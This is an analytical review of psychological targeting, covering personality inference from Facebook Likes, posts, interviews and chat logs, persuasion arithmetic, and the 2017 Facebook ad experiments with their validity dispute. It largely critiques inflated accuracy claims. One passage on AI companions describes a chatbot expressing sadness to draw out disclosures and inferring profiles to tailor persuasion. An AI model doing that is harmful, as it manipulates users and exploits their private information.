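# Persuasion targeted by inferred psychological profiles: evidence from social media and the risk from AI companions

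## What psychological targeting is and how it is measured

Psychological targeting is the practice of choosing or writing a message to fit the recipient's personality or mood, which the sender has inferred from behaviour rather than asked about. Matz, Appel and Kosinski (2020), in *Privacy in the Age of Psychological Targeting*, describe it as extracting psychological profiles from "digital footprints", such as Facebook Likes, tweets and credit card records, to influence attitudes, emotions or behaviour at scale. It is a form of microtargeting, which means sending different messages to small groups or individuals based on any data about them. A shop that posts nappy coupons to new parents is microtargeting. The targeting becomes psychological if the shop infers that a parent is anxious and words the coupon to suit.

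### From consumer surveys to chat logs

Long before the internet, market researchers were dividing audiences by personality, values or motives instead of age, income or place, a method they call psychographic segmentation. Daniel Yankelovich argued for non-demographic segmentation in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1964. *Rediscovering Market Segmentation* (Yankelovich and Meer, 2006), which he later co-wrote, reports that by then many Americans without much education had become affluent and others with sophisticated tastes had become careful about price, so age and income no longer predicted what people would buy.

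Researchers turned to attitude surveys and grouped respondents who gave similar answers. In a review of the field, Wells (1975) presented case histories of five uses of psychographic research and counted 32 definitions of "life style" and "psychographics" in about two dozen papers. The best-known commercial system followed in 1978, when Arnold Mitchell and colleagues at the Stanford Research Institute launched Values and Lifestyles (VALS), which sorted consumers into nine psychological types. Scores of companies and advertising agencies signed up for it.

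Yankelovich came to think that psychographics had gone wrong. He and Meer argued that it could make people feel warmly about a brand but was very weak at predicting purchases. For example, a heating and cooling company's agency wrote entertaining ads around five character types, including a traditionalist husband who botches a repair. Every segment contained the same number of the company's customers, so the segments didn't help the firm identify who might upgrade. Yankelovich was not neutral, since he was defending his own version of segmentation. But the objection applies to all later psychological targeting, because an accurate description of someone's character can be useless for predicting what that person will do.

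Advertisers also had no practical way to give millions of people a questionnaire before showing them an ad. *Using Big Data as a Window into Consumers' Psychology* (Matz and Netzer, 2017) gives the example of a mobile phone company that wanted to reach extraverts but could do little more than buy time on television programmes it believed they watched.

Facebook Likes offered a way round this. An application called myPersonality had collected the Likes of millions of users alongside their scores on a 100-question personality test, so a researcher could calculate the average personality of the people who liked any given page. Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, used such averages to target real advertisements. Political consultants adopted the idea too. According to *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*,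 the chief executive of Cambridge Analytica promoted his company's supposed success at swaying voters through their psychological vulnerabilities.

Chat logs are the newest source, and they can hold months of a person's own sentences, whereas a Like records one tap on a page. Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) collected 62,090 ChatGPT conversations from 668 people and trained models that inferred some of the users' personality traits better than chance (*Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*). Zaman and Garimella (2026) studied the complete ChatGPT histories donated by 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, and found personal information in 34.5% of the 1.24 million messages (*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*).

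### Traits and moods

Most of this research describes personality with the Big Five, which scores people on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Noba's *Personality Traits*, a psychology textbook module, illustrates each trait with an everyday example. Someone high in openness enjoys seeing people with new kinds of haircuts and body piercings. A very conscientious person is never late for a date, and an extravert is the life of the party. Someone high in agreeableness tends to go along with other people's political opinions, and someone high in neuroticism constantly worries about little things.

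These traits are scales, and most people score near the middle. In an advertising study, "introvert" means someone on the lower part of the extraversion scale, often someone the researchers picked because the signs were extreme. The scales are also mostly independent, so knowing how extraverted someone is reveals very little about whether they worry. Psychologists have long disputed how much traits explain. In 1968 Walter Mischel argued that people behave far less consistently across situations than trait theory implies. For example, a child who cheats on tests may follow every rule in a game. If Mischel was even partly right, a perfect personality score would still predict any single decision poorly.

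Traits differ between people and last for years, while moods and other psychological states change within one person over hours or days. Matz and Netzer note that people in a good mood rely more on mental shortcuts and judge products more favourably, so advertisers have reason to consider timing as well as personality. They also report that researchers have predicted mood from speech, video, wearable devices, phone sensors and the weather. But an estimate of mood is soon out of date, and software can record a mood as a trait. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, audited 179,057 ChatGPT conversations and found that the memory feature, which keeps notes on a user from one chat to the next, condensed temporary symptoms into permanent diagnostic traits. For example, a week of bad sleep could be recorded as a sleep disorder.

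### Four steps, and how each can fail

Psychological targeting requires someone to collect data, infer a trait from it, choose or write a message to match, and deliver that message to the right person. One of the 2017 campaigns, for a British beauty retailer, illustrates these steps. The researchers used the Likes and test scores in the myPersonality database. They picked the ten Likes whose fans had the highest average extraversion (such as "Making People Laugh") and the ten whose fans had the lowest (such as "Stargate"), and treated any one of these Likes as a sign that a person was extraverted or introverted. The ads reproduced in *Using Consumers' Digital Footprints for More Persuasive Mass Communication* (Matz and Kosinski, 2019) include "Dance like no one's watching (but they totally are)" for extraverts and "Beauty doesn't have to shout" for introverts. Facebook's advertising system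 then showed the ads to women associated with the chosen Likes.

Collection fails when the data are missing. The campaign could not reach a woman who had liked none of the listed pages, however extraverted she was. Inference can also go wrong when an indicator stops predicting a trait. Matz and colleagues suggest that liking "Game of Thrones" may have marked out introverts when the series began in 2011 and lost that value as the audience became mainstream. Inference from chat logs is also prone to error. After redaction had removed what users wrote about themselves, the model that Zaman and Garimella tested misclassified half of the women as men and about half of the Pakistani users as another nationality, often American or British. It correctly identified no user aged 45 or above. One would expect these demographic facts to be easier to infer than neuroticism.

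A message tailored to introverts can fail because the copywriter is wrong about what introverts like, or because introversion has no bearing on the product. Generative AI has made tailored messages cheap to write. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* reports tests of AI-generated iPhone ads aimed at different personalities.

Delivery is the step that outsiders most often overlook, because the advertiser and the platform share control of it. The advertiser defines who is eligible to see an ad. In 2017 Facebook did not let advertisers select people by personality, so Matz and colleagues did it indirectly through Likes. The platform then uses an ad delivery algorithm to select among the eligible people, based on predicted responses and advertisers' bids. If extraverts click on an ad about parties, the algorithm may show it to more extraverts, even if neither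 the advertiser nor the platform has calculated an extraversion score. Researchers comparing two ads therefore face a problem called divergent delivery, in which the algorithm shows the ads to different kinds of people, so the results are not strictly comparable.

Errors compound across the steps. Suppose there are two ads, the inference is right for 70 people in 100, and delivery follows the inference 80% of the time. Then 56 people get the ad meant for them, and another 6 get it by accident because a delivery mistake cancels an inference mistake. The total is 62 in 100, compared with 50 if the ads were assigned at random. An unsuccessful campaign may have failed at any of the steps, and an experiment that takes personality from a questionnaire and shows the message on a laboratory screen tests only the third step.

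A chatbot can combine all four. The conversation supplies the data, the same model can infer the profile and write the reply, and the reply goes straight to the person who typed. This largely removes the risk of reaching the wrong person, but the model can still infer the wrong profile or word the reply badly.

### Reading the numbers

Studies of prediction usually report a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of scores move together. If a program's estimates of extraversion correlate at 0.4 with people's questionnaire scores, and both follow the usual bell curve, the program puts about 63 people in 100 on the correct side of the average, compared with 50 by guessing. The questionnaire scores are also imperfect, since people flatter themselves in their answers.

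Studies of persuasion compare rates. A rise from 40% to 43% is an increase of 3 percentage points (pp), or a relative increase of 7.5%, and press releases tend to report the larger figure. Advertising researchers use the conversion rate, the share of people who buy the product or install the app. This rate depends heavily on whether it is calculated from the number of people reached or the number of clicks. The beauty campaign reached 3,129,993 people and led to 390 purchases, a conversion rate of 0.012%. As a share of the 10,346 clicks, the same purchases give a rate of 3.8%.

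Many of these papers give their main result as an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, and the odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in another. If half of one group buys and 60% of another does, the odds are 1 and 1.5, so the odds ratio is 1.5 and the purchase rates differ by 10 pp. If 10 in every 100,000 people buy in one group and 15 in every 100,000 in the other, the odds ratio is again 1.5, but the rates differ by 0.005 pp, which is two thousand times smaller. Without the underlying rates, readers can therefore learn very little from an odds ratio about how many people changed their behaviour.

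Even a well-reported difference depends on what the researchers compared. For example, a city that wants support for a new tram line might split its voters at random into four groups.

| What the group receives | Support afterwards |
|---|---|
| No message | 40% |
| A message written for the opposite personality | 43% |
| A good message, the same for everybody | 45% |
| A message fitted to the reader's personality | 46% |

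The total persuasive effect of the fitted message, compared with no message, is 6 pp. The personalisation gain, which is the extra effect of a tailored message compared with a good untailored one, is 1 pp. Without voter profiles, the city could still achieve 5 pp with the untailored message. Comparing the fitted message with the mismatched one gives a difference of 3 pp, which overstates the personalisation gain threefold because most of that difference comes from the harm done by sending people the wrong message.

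Two of the three field experiments by Matz and colleagues made this matched-against-mismatched comparison. When both audiences see both ads, a better-written ad does better with everyone, so each ad does better with its own audience only if it fits that audience. The third experiment compared a tailored ad with the company's standard one. That is closer to the choice an advertiser faces, but it makes it harder to rule out that the tailored ad was just a better ad.

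### AI companions

An AI companion is a chatbot built or used for a continuing personal relationship, and not only for tasks. Well-known examples are Replika, which the company Luka launched in 2017, and Character.AI. California and New York have defined such systems in law, and Rijo (2026) summarises both definitions in *Explaining companion chatbot*. California's covers systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship across many interactions. New York's is narrower and requires the system to remember earlier sessions, ask emotional questions without prompting, and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. Both exempt customer service bots and systems marketed for efficiency or technical help. Rijo concludes that a system's function determines whether it counts as a companion, regardless of how it is marketed, though the exemption for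 systems marketed for efficiency or technical help seems to contradict this.

The "or used" in the definition matters because people also confide in general assistants. The Future of Privacy Forum, in *"Personality vs. Personalization" in AI Systems*, notes that most providers of general-purpose systems now offer personality-like features, and that users can create their own companion with written instructions. *Do Attachment Styles Shape ChatGPT Usage?* (2026) compared attachment questionnaires from 168 people with their ChatGPT histories. People high in attachment anxiety, roughly a fear of losing those close to them, were more dependent on ChatGPT and more emotionally engaged with it.

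Relational intimacy, the closeness, trust and self-disclosure that build up between a user and a chatbot, could increase the chatbot's influence in two ways. Trust might make everything the chatbot says more persuasive, which would raise the total effect even if the system knew nothing about the user. Disclosure might give it a better profile of the user, which would raise the personalisation gain. The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that the two reinforce each other, since a chatbot that expresses sadness when a user stops confiding in it may get the user to reveal more of the details used for personalisation.

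### Persuasion and manipulation

Writers disagree about when persuasion becomes manipulation. Some look for hidden intent, and *Online reading habits can reveal personality traits* calls it "arguably" manipulative for that reason to match messages to people's personalities without their awareness. Others ask whether the message bypasses the person's reasoning or exploits a weakness. These tests can give different results. A casino that openly tells compulsive gamblers why it chose them exploits a weakness without hiding its intent. The women who saw "Beauty doesn't have to shout" did not know why they were seeing it, but the message exploited no obvious weakness.

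## Prediction studies: how well traits can be inferred from online behaviour

To build a model that predicts traits, researchers need behaviour records and test scores from the same people. Much of the early work took both from the myPersonality data.

### Building a model from Likes

Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, first built a table with a row for each of 58,466 American volunteers and a column for each of 55,814 Likes. They entered a 1 where the person had liked the item and a 0 everywhere else. The average person had 170 Likes, so more than 99% of the table was zeros.

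The table had almost as many columns as people, so a statistical model fitted to it directly would find many pages that happened to correlate with extraversion only in this sample. The researchers therefore compressed the table with singular-value decomposition, which replaces Likes that tend to occur together with a smaller number of summary scores. If people who like one rapper usually like several others, a single score can represent all of them. This reduced each person's data from 55,814 ones and zeros to 100 scores.

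The researchers then used regression, which gives each summary score a weight, chosen so that the weighted total comes as close as possible to people's questionnaire results. Most of the volunteers had taken a 20-question version of the personality test. To test whether the weights worked for people whose data hadn't been used to set them, the researchers divided the sample into ten parts, fitted the model on nine and predicted the questionnaire results of the tenth, repeating this until they had predicted the results for every part.

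The predictions correlated with the questionnaire scores at 0.43 for openness, 0.40 for extraversion, and no more than 0.30 for the other three traits. They were much more accurate for age, at 0.75. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the differences between people that the prediction accounts for, so the Likes accounted for 16% of the differences in extraversion.

Many of the useful Likes had no obvious connection with what they predicted. Liking "Curly Fries", for example, was one of the best predictors of high intelligence. Fewer than 5% of the users whom the researchers classed as gay had liked an explicitly gay page, so the model had to rely on weak hints from popular pages, such as "Britney Spears". People therefore can't protect themselves just by avoiding obviously revealing pages. Kosinski and colleagues also suggested that insurance ads might emphasise security to neurotic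 people. The paper discloses that Stillwell owned the myPersonality application and earned revenue from it.

The paper's summary reports that the model tells gay from straight men in 88% of cases, and Democrats from Republicans in 85%. Both figures measure how well the model ranks pairs of people. If someone picks one gay man and one straight man at random, the model gives the gay man the higher score 88% of the time. The figures are easy to misread as the share of people classified correctly. Only 4.3% of men in the sample had listed an interest in men alone, so a program that labelled every man straight would have been right about 95.7% of them without identifying any gay men.

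### Likes against friends and spouses

*Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015) compared predictions from Facebook Likes with judgments by Facebook friends. The 86,220 volunteers had taken a 100-question personality test. Predictions from Likes correlated with their test scores at 0.56, and friends' judgments at 0.49. The 100-question test is a less noisy measure than the 20-question test used in the 2013 study, which may explain part of the improvement in prediction since then.

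In publicising the result, Stanford University (2015) said the model needed 10 Likes to judge a person's traits more accurately than a work colleague could, 70 to outperform a friend or roommate, 150 for a family member and 300 for a spouse. The average Facebook user had about 227 Likes.

But the model and the spouse had different tasks. The model was trained on thousands of people's answers to the questionnaire it was predicting, while the human judges filled in a ten-item form about someone they knew. The researchers also scored both against the subject's own answers, so a husband who correctly thinks his wife is less tidy than she believes would be scored as less accurate.

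Youyou and colleagues partly answered this objection. The model's judgments also predicted substance use, political attitudes and physical health better than the friends' judgments did, and predicted some outcomes better than people's own self-ratings. These results are harder to dismiss, though a model trained on Likes has an unfair advantage in predicting political attitudes, since people Like politicians' pages.

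Later research has mostly found correlations below 0.56. According to *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits*, a meta-analysis by Azucar, Marengo and Settanni found correlations ranging from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion. Marengo and Montag's 2020 meta-analysis found an average of about 0.3, and predictions were better when researchers combined several kinds of data. Likes are therefore informative about groups but rather unreliable for inferring any one person's traits.

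### Language models

Anyone can ask a large language model to rate a person's personality from their posts, without first training it on personality test scores. Researchers call this zero-shot inference. It removes the main practical obstacle to building a trait model, which was finding thousands of people willing to take the test.

In *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (2023), Peters and Matz used large language models to infer traits from Facebook status updates. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) reports that the inferred scores had correlations of 0.29 to 0.33 with self-reported scores, close to what purpose-built models achieve. Marengo, Montag and Settanni found weaker correlations in *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models* (2025). They gave GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro two years of posts by 1,214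 Italian Facebook users. Even after they averaged both models' ratings over both years, the correlations ranged from 0.13 for neuroticism to 0.23 for extraversion.

The two language models agreed with each other far more than either agreed with the users, and their ratings of extraversion correlated at 0.83. Marengo and colleagues take this as a sign that both models detect the same real signals. That may be so, but the models would also agree if both had learned the same stereotypes about how extraverts write. A company that checked one model against another would therefore learn little about whether either was right.

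Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, tested three language models on interviews in which American adults talked about recent events in their lives. The models gave very similar answers when the researchers repeated the request, but the answers were inaccurate. In the main test, the highest correlation was 0.25, for conscientiousness, and no model exceeded 0.15 on any other trait. Extracts of about 100 words were nearly useless for inferring personality. Correlations were higher with extracts of about 1,000 words, but using the full transcripts did not raise them further.

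A newer model did no better on the same interviews. In *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) prompted GPT-5 mini and got a best correlation of 0.158, with a slightly negative correlation for extraversion. GPT-5 mini is a small model, so the result doesn't show what larger ones can do. Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on examples with known answers, worked much better. After the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini on interviews with about 400 of the participants, its correlations for the remaining hundred or so reached 0.718 for conscientiousness and 0.631 for agreeableness, but it still failed completely on openness.

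Those would be the best figures in this literature, but there is reason for caution. The participants came from five separate studies, of firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis, people recovering from injury or trauma, first-year students and other adults, and the interview questions differed between studies. If the groups had different average scores, a model could do well by identifying a person's group and predicting that group's average. A single split of the pooled sample can't rule this out. In the same paper, a simpler model predicted conscientiousness better after training on 82 people than after training on 414, which would fit reliance on a crude cue of this kind, though the researchers suggest that they may have tuned that model badly. *From direct scoring to cue integration* warns more generally that a model may detect patterns that go with personality labels without capturing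 why those patterns matter.

The strongest zero-shot result comes from *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, by Wright, Ringwald and colleagues. They had language models read the video diaries or spontaneous spoken thoughts of more than 160 people and answer a personality questionnaire as each person would. According to the University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell*, the scores came very close to self-ratings and predicted people's emotions, stress and mental health diagnoses. The article also says that the scores often matched self-ratings better than friends' or relatives' ratings do, but that the study did not test this, so the comparison presumably rests on earlier research. It is unclear why these models did so much better than the ones Zhu and colleagues prompted. Perhaps people reveal more when they talk about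 whatever is on their mind than when an interviewer asks about a frightening day at work.

### Real chat histories

The donated ChatGPT logs that Cögendez and colleagues studied are the more relevant evidence, because people mostly don't talk to ChatGPT as they would to a diary. The researchers fine-tuned a fairly small language model, RoBERTa, to sort users into three levels on each trait. Desmarais (2026) reports in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* that accuracy reached 61% at best. Guessing would give about 33% if the three levels were equally common. The model did well on agreeableness and emotional stability and badly on conscientiousness, and its accuracy improved with longer chat histories.

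Accuracy also depended on the topic of conversation. In chats about relationships and personal reflection, the type people have with AI companions, accuracy for extraversion was 44% above the baseline in relative terms. If the baseline was one in three, the predictions were correct for only about 48% of users.

How someone uses a chatbot seems to reveal much less about their traits than what they write. In *Role of Personality in Conversational Information Seeking* (2026), users' traits did not reliably predict how many turns they took, how many questions they asked or how long they stayed. Extraverts wrote slightly longer messages, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

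A chatbot can also ask questions to draw out information relevant to personality, which is impossible with an archive of posts, as *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024) points out. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* tested this approach, using guided conversations, against a 50-question test and found correlations of 0.38 to 0.58. The study had only 33 participants, so these figures could easily be far off. Still, they suggest that a few well-chosen questions may reveal more about personality than a long history of everyday requests, such as for recipes or spreadsheet help.

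No trait has consistently been the easiest to infer. Openness was the trait best predicted from Facebook Likes, but the fine-tuned interview model predicted it very poorly. That model did best on conscientiousness, which was the trait predicted least well from the ChatGPT logs. Anyone planning to infer a trait from a new source of data would have to test how well it can be predicted from that source.

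### The questionnaire as yardstick

All these studies check their predictions against questionnaires, which are noisy. When people took the openness test used by Kosinski and colleagues twice, their two scores correlated at only 0.50. Predictions from Likes correlated with test scores at 0.43, so Kosinski and colleagues concluded that Likes were roughly as informative as the test itself. This is true of that test, but its low reliability made it easier to match.

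Noise in a personality questionnaire lowers the correlation between a model's predictions and the questionnaire scores. Researchers sometimes correct for this by dividing the correlation by the square root of the questionnaire's reliability. Marengo and colleagues used a test with only two questions per trait, and its reliability for openness was 0.42 out of a possible 1. The correction raises their correlation from 0.20 to 0.31. Their abstract gives only corrected figures, so readers who compare them with raw figures from other papers will overrate the language models. The same correction would raise the fine-tuned interview model's correlation from 0.718 to about 0.86. That would make a 15-minute conversation almost as good as a perfect personality test, which is another reason to doubt the 0.718 figure.

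A longer test would reduce the noise, but it would still record what people believe or are willing to admit about themselves. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge in the 2026 paper that their models predict self-reported scores and do not measure personality directly. If someone wrongly thinks he is calm and the model correctly predicts that he isn't, the prediction will count as an error.

Accuracy can also differ between groups, which researchers have studied too little. About three quarters of the Italian sample were women, and a similar share were under 26. Wright and colleagues did not test for differences by age, gender or race. Both of the models that Marengo and colleagues tested gave people lower scores for agreeableness and conscientiousness than people gave themselves. If the error is the same for everyone, the ranking does not change, so a sender targeting the least agreeable half of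 the audience is unaffected, but one who uses a fixed cut-off would put too many people in the disagreeable group. If the error is larger for some groups than others, a sender who believes they are sorting people by personality will partly be sorting them by age, sex or nationality.

Some of the accuracy may also come from demographics. In the meta-analysis by Azucar and colleagues, adding demographic information improved the prediction of agreeableness and neuroticism. Women score somewhat higher than men on both, on average, so a model can partly predict neuroticism by inferring the writer's sex. An advertiser could target by sex with an ordinary targeting menu. Marengo and colleagues controlled for sex and age in their correlations, which makes their low figures a fairer estimate of what psychological inference adds.

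### What accuracy is worth to a sender

A sender who has two messages only needs to know which half of the audience a person belongs to. If predicted and true scores are jointly normal (each follows a bell curve, and so does any weighted sum of them) with correlation r, the chance q of putting someone on the correct side of the median is:

q = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

The formula comes from treating the audience as a round cloud of points, in which the true score increases in one direction and the predicted score in another. The cosine of the angle between the two directions is r, so a higher correlation means a smaller angle. For each score, a line through the centre at right angles to its direction separates high scores from low ones. The prediction is wrong only for people on the high side of one line and the low side of the other, who fall in two opposite wedges, each as wide as the angle between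 the directions. When r is 0.4, that angle is about 66 degrees, so the wedges take up 66/180 of the cloud, or 37%. The prediction is right for the other 63%.

Now suppose that a blood donation charity has one message for extraverts and another for introverts, and that the two groups are the same size. A matching message increases sign-ups by m and a mismatching one by u. Random allocation produces the average of the two, (m + u)/2. Targeting produces m for a share q of people and u for the rest. Subtracting one from the other gives the gain from targeting:

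gain = (q − 1/2)(m − u)

If m is 3 pp and u is 1 pp, random allocation raises sign-ups by 2 pp, targeting with a correlation of 0.4 raises them by 2.26 pp, and targeting with perfect knowledge of personality would raise them by 3 pp. In an audience of a million, targeting with a correlation of 0.4 therefore adds about 2,600 donors compared with random allocation, while perfect knowledge would add 10,000.

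| Correlation | Where a study found it | Correct side of median | Gain over random allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | Prompted GPT-5 mini, conscientiousness | 55% | 0.10 pp |
| 0.23 | Italian Facebook posts, extraversion | 57% | 0.15 pp |
| 0.40 | Likes in 2013, extraversion | 63% | 0.26 pp |
| 0.56 | Likes in 2015, average | 69% | 0.38 pp |
| 0.72 | Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, conscientiousness | 76% | 0.51 pp |
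| 1.00 | Perfect knowledge | 100% | 1.00 pp |

The charity could do better by writing only to people with extreme predictions. If predicted and actual extraversion correlate at 0.4, about 77% of people in the top tenth of predictions are above the median in extraversion. But the charity would then ignore everyone in the middle. It would also have to trust the scores, and *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* notes that when Piastra and Catellani had ChatGPT-4 rate its confidence in its own personality estimates, the ratings were a poor guide to how accurate the estimates were.

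Random allocation is a weak comparison, however, because a sensible charity would instead test both messages and send the better one to everybody. Suppose that there are equal numbers of extraverts and introverts, and that the message for extraverts, about donating with friends, raises sign-ups by 5 pp among extraverts and 3 pp among introverts. The message for introverts raises them by 1 pp among extraverts and 2 pp among introverts. Matched messages then average 3.5 pp and mismatched ones 2 pp, so matching would appear to work in an experiment that compared the two. But sending everybody the message about friends gives 4 pp. Even perfect knowledge of everyone's personality could not improve on this, because that message is the best one for both groups, and matching reduces the gain among introverts from 3 pp to 2 pp.

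Targeting can do worse than sending everyone the same message, even when each message is the best one for its own group. Suppose the message about friends beats the quiet one by 2 percentage points among extraverts, and the quiet one wins by 1 point among introverts. The charity then loses twice as much by mistakenly sending an extravert the quiet message as it gains by sending it to an introvert. Targeting therefore does better than sending everyone the message about friends only if it is right more than two thirds of the time, which requires a correlation above 0.5. The 2013 model did not reach that correlation for any of the five traits.

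## Field experiments: personality-matched advertising on Facebook and Instagram

The three campaigns that Matz and colleagues reported in 2017 used far less information about each person than the 2013 prediction model, which drew on an average of 170 Likes. Facebook's advertising system let advertisers combine Likes only with "or", so they could reach people who liked "Making People Laugh" or "Meeting New People" but couldn't require both. One Like was therefore enough to put a woman in the extraverted audience.

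For the beauty retailer's campaign, the researchers kept only Likes that had at least 400 fans in the myPersonality database and whose fans were close to average on the other four traits. Otherwise an audience of extraverts might also have been unusually agreeable or open. Fans of the extraverted Likes scored 0.54 standard deviations above the average for extraversion, while fans of the introverted Likes scored only 0.20 below it. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread, and about two thirds of people fall within one of the average.) If the scores in each group follow a bell curve of normal width, about 71% of the "extraverts" were above average in extraversion, but only 58% of the "introverts" were below it. Averaged across the two groups, about 64% were classified correctly, close to what a correlation of 0.4 would give.

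The method identified introverts only a little better than chance, so the title of Columbia Business School's article about the research, *Just One Click Can Reveal Your Most Basic Motivations*, overstates what it can do. The personality scores came from Americans who took the test between 2007 and 2012, whereas the women who saw the beauty ads were British.

### The three campaigns

The beauty ads ran on Facebook for seven days, to women aged 18 to 40. Designers made five ads for each personality, and 38 female judges rated the extraverted ads as clearly more extraverted. Both audiences saw both sets of ads. The matching ads reached 1,576,505 people and led to 238 purchases, while the mismatching ads reached 1,553,488 people and led to 152. The purchase rate was 1.54 times as high with matching ads, which is where the paper's "up to 50% more purchases" comes from. Matching added about 5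 purchases per 100,000 people reached.

That is a tiny effect on the people who saw the ads, but it might still matter to a shop. Going by the costs in the paper, the researchers spent about £1,920 on the matching ads and nearly the same on the mismatching ones, or about £8 per purchase with matching ads and £12.70 with mismatching ads.

The second campaign advertised a crossword app to Americans for twelve days on Facebook, Instagram and Audience Network, through which Facebook places ads in other companies' apps and websites. One ad was designed to appeal to people high in openness and the other to people low in it. The Likes used to identify low openness included "Farm Town" and the singer Uncle Kracker. The campaign reached 84,176 people, of whom 500 installed the app. The install rate was about 1.3 times as high when the ad matched the audience's level of openness as when it didn't.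 The main results pool the three placements, so they don't show whether matching worked on Instagram.

The table gives purchases or installs per 100,000 people reached, calculated from the counts that Matz and colleagues report.

| Campaign and audience | Matching ad | Mismatching ad |
|---|---|---|
| Beauty retailer, introverts | 15.9 | 8.1 |
| Beauty retailer, extraverts | 14.4 | 11.4 |
| Crossword app, low openness | 956 | 415 |
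| Crossword app, high openness | 478 | 537 |

The crossword effect came entirely from people low in openness. Those high in openness installed the app slightly more often after seeing the ad meant for the other group, although that difference could easily be due to chance. "Farm Town" is a Facebook game, so some people were in the low-openness audience because they liked casual games. Their response to the ad for a puzzle app may have had little to do with openness.

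The third campaign promoted a bubble-shooting game to American women aged 35 and over who were connected on Facebook to similar games. The myPersonality data suggested that this audience was rather introverted. The researchers tested the company's standard text, which began "Ready? FIRE! Grab the latest puzzle shooter now!", against "Phew! Hard day? How about a puzzle to wind down with?", using the same picture for both. The gentler text led to 374 installs per 100,000 people and the standard text to 324.

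This last result is weak evidence for matching, because the experiment compared only two texts and did not test them on extraverts, so the gentler text may have worked better for everyone. Matz and colleagues cite a supplementary analysis as evidence that general appeal was not the only cause, but it may still have contributed.

The effect also appeared at different stages in different campaigns. In the beauty campaign, 0.33% of people clicked whether or not the ad matched their personality, but 4.6% of those who clicked on a matching ad bought something, compared with 3.0% of those who clicked on a mismatched one. In both app campaigns, the tailored ad attracted more clicks, but the people who clicked were no more likely to install the app. This inconsistency is odd if matching ads to personality works in one particular way.

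### Matching compared with the best single ad

The counts in the table allow this fairer comparison. The beauty retailer's introverted ads did better overall. If the company had shown them to both audiences, and the audiences were equal in size, it could have expected about 13.6 purchases per 100,000 people. Matching ads to personality produced 15.1, so knowing the audience's personality added about 1.5 purchases per 100,000, less than a third of the headline difference.

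Even that gain is uncertain. It depends on the extraverts, who made 117 purchases after seeing the extraverted ads and 90 after seeing the introverted ones. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in ten if the two sets of ads were equally effective.

Matching ads to personality did not help the crossword app. The ad for people low in openness did better with both audiences, so the company would have got slightly more installs by showing it to everyone. This is like the case of the blood donation charity whose message about donating with friends was also best for introverts.

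Matz and colleagues call their findings a conservative estimate, because predictions from a person's full history of Likes would be more accurate than predictions from a single Like. That is reasonable, but better inference could not have helped the crossword company if one ad was best for both groups. The researchers also chose Likes from the extremes of each trait, and most of an advertiser's customers are nearer the middle, where matching probably matters less.

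### How Facebook chooses who sees an ad

All these comparisons assume that similar people saw the ads being compared. Whether they did depends on how Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, delivers ads. Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025) describe this process in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*.

An advertiser chooses an objective, such as clicks or purchases, and sets an audience, a budget and a bid. Each time a user could see an ad, the system holds an auction among all the ads aimed at that user. It picks the winner by combining each bid with a measure of the ad's relevance, so the highest bid doesn't necessarily win. Relevance depends on the predicted chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants and on the expected quality of the ad for that user.

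As a simplified example, a perfume shop might bid £10 for a purchase by a user whose chance of buying is 2 in 10,000, so showing the ad is worth 0.2p. A bookshop might bid only £4, but the same user has a 10 in 10,000 chance of buying a book, so its ad is worth 0.4p and wins. For another user, the perfume shop would win. Each shop's ad therefore goes disproportionately to the people the system predicts will respond to it, even if both shops have asked for the same audience.

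Competition between advertisers also affects who sees an ad. If others bid heavily for young women, an ad with a modest bid will reach fewer of them, even if its advertiser didn't request this.

### The dispute over the 2017 results

In *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity* (2018), Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected that Matz and colleagues had not randomly assigned users to ads. Matz and colleagues chose the audiences, but Facebook chose which members of each audience saw which ad. The matching ads could therefore have sold more because Facebook showed them to more willing buyers, even if the wording made no difference.

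*Reply to Eckles et al.* agrees that delivery algorithms can threaten the validity of field studies in general, but says they are unlikely to explain the original results. The original paper offers some support for this view. The effects remained after the researchers controlled for age, and in the crossword study for sex as well. The crossed design also rules out the simplest version of the objection, that Facebook finds better buyers for one ad wherever it runs. To produce the beauty campaign's results, Facebook would have had to find better buyers for the introverted ads in one audience and for the extraverted ads in the other.

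But a small difference between the audiences could be enough, because purchases are so rare. Imagine that nearly all the purchases came from keen cosmetics shoppers, who make up 1 woman in 1,000, and that a tenth of them buy after seeing any of the ads. An ad shown to a typical sample of women would then lead to 10 purchases per 100,000. If Facebook happened to show the matching ads to 1.5 keen shoppers per 1,000 women, those ads would lead to 15. That is almost exactly the observed difference, but it would come from changing only 0.05% of the audience, and controlling for age would not reveal the change.

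Each of the first two experiments had only four combinations of ad and audience. If delivery varied between combinations for reasons unrelated to personality, having millions of users would do little to average out that variation. The paper's significance tests treat users as independent, so they would make the results look more certain than they are. In the crossword campaign, one ad reached 18,210 people in the low-openness audience and the other reached 8,926, which is a sign of uneven delivery, though unequal budgets could explain it.

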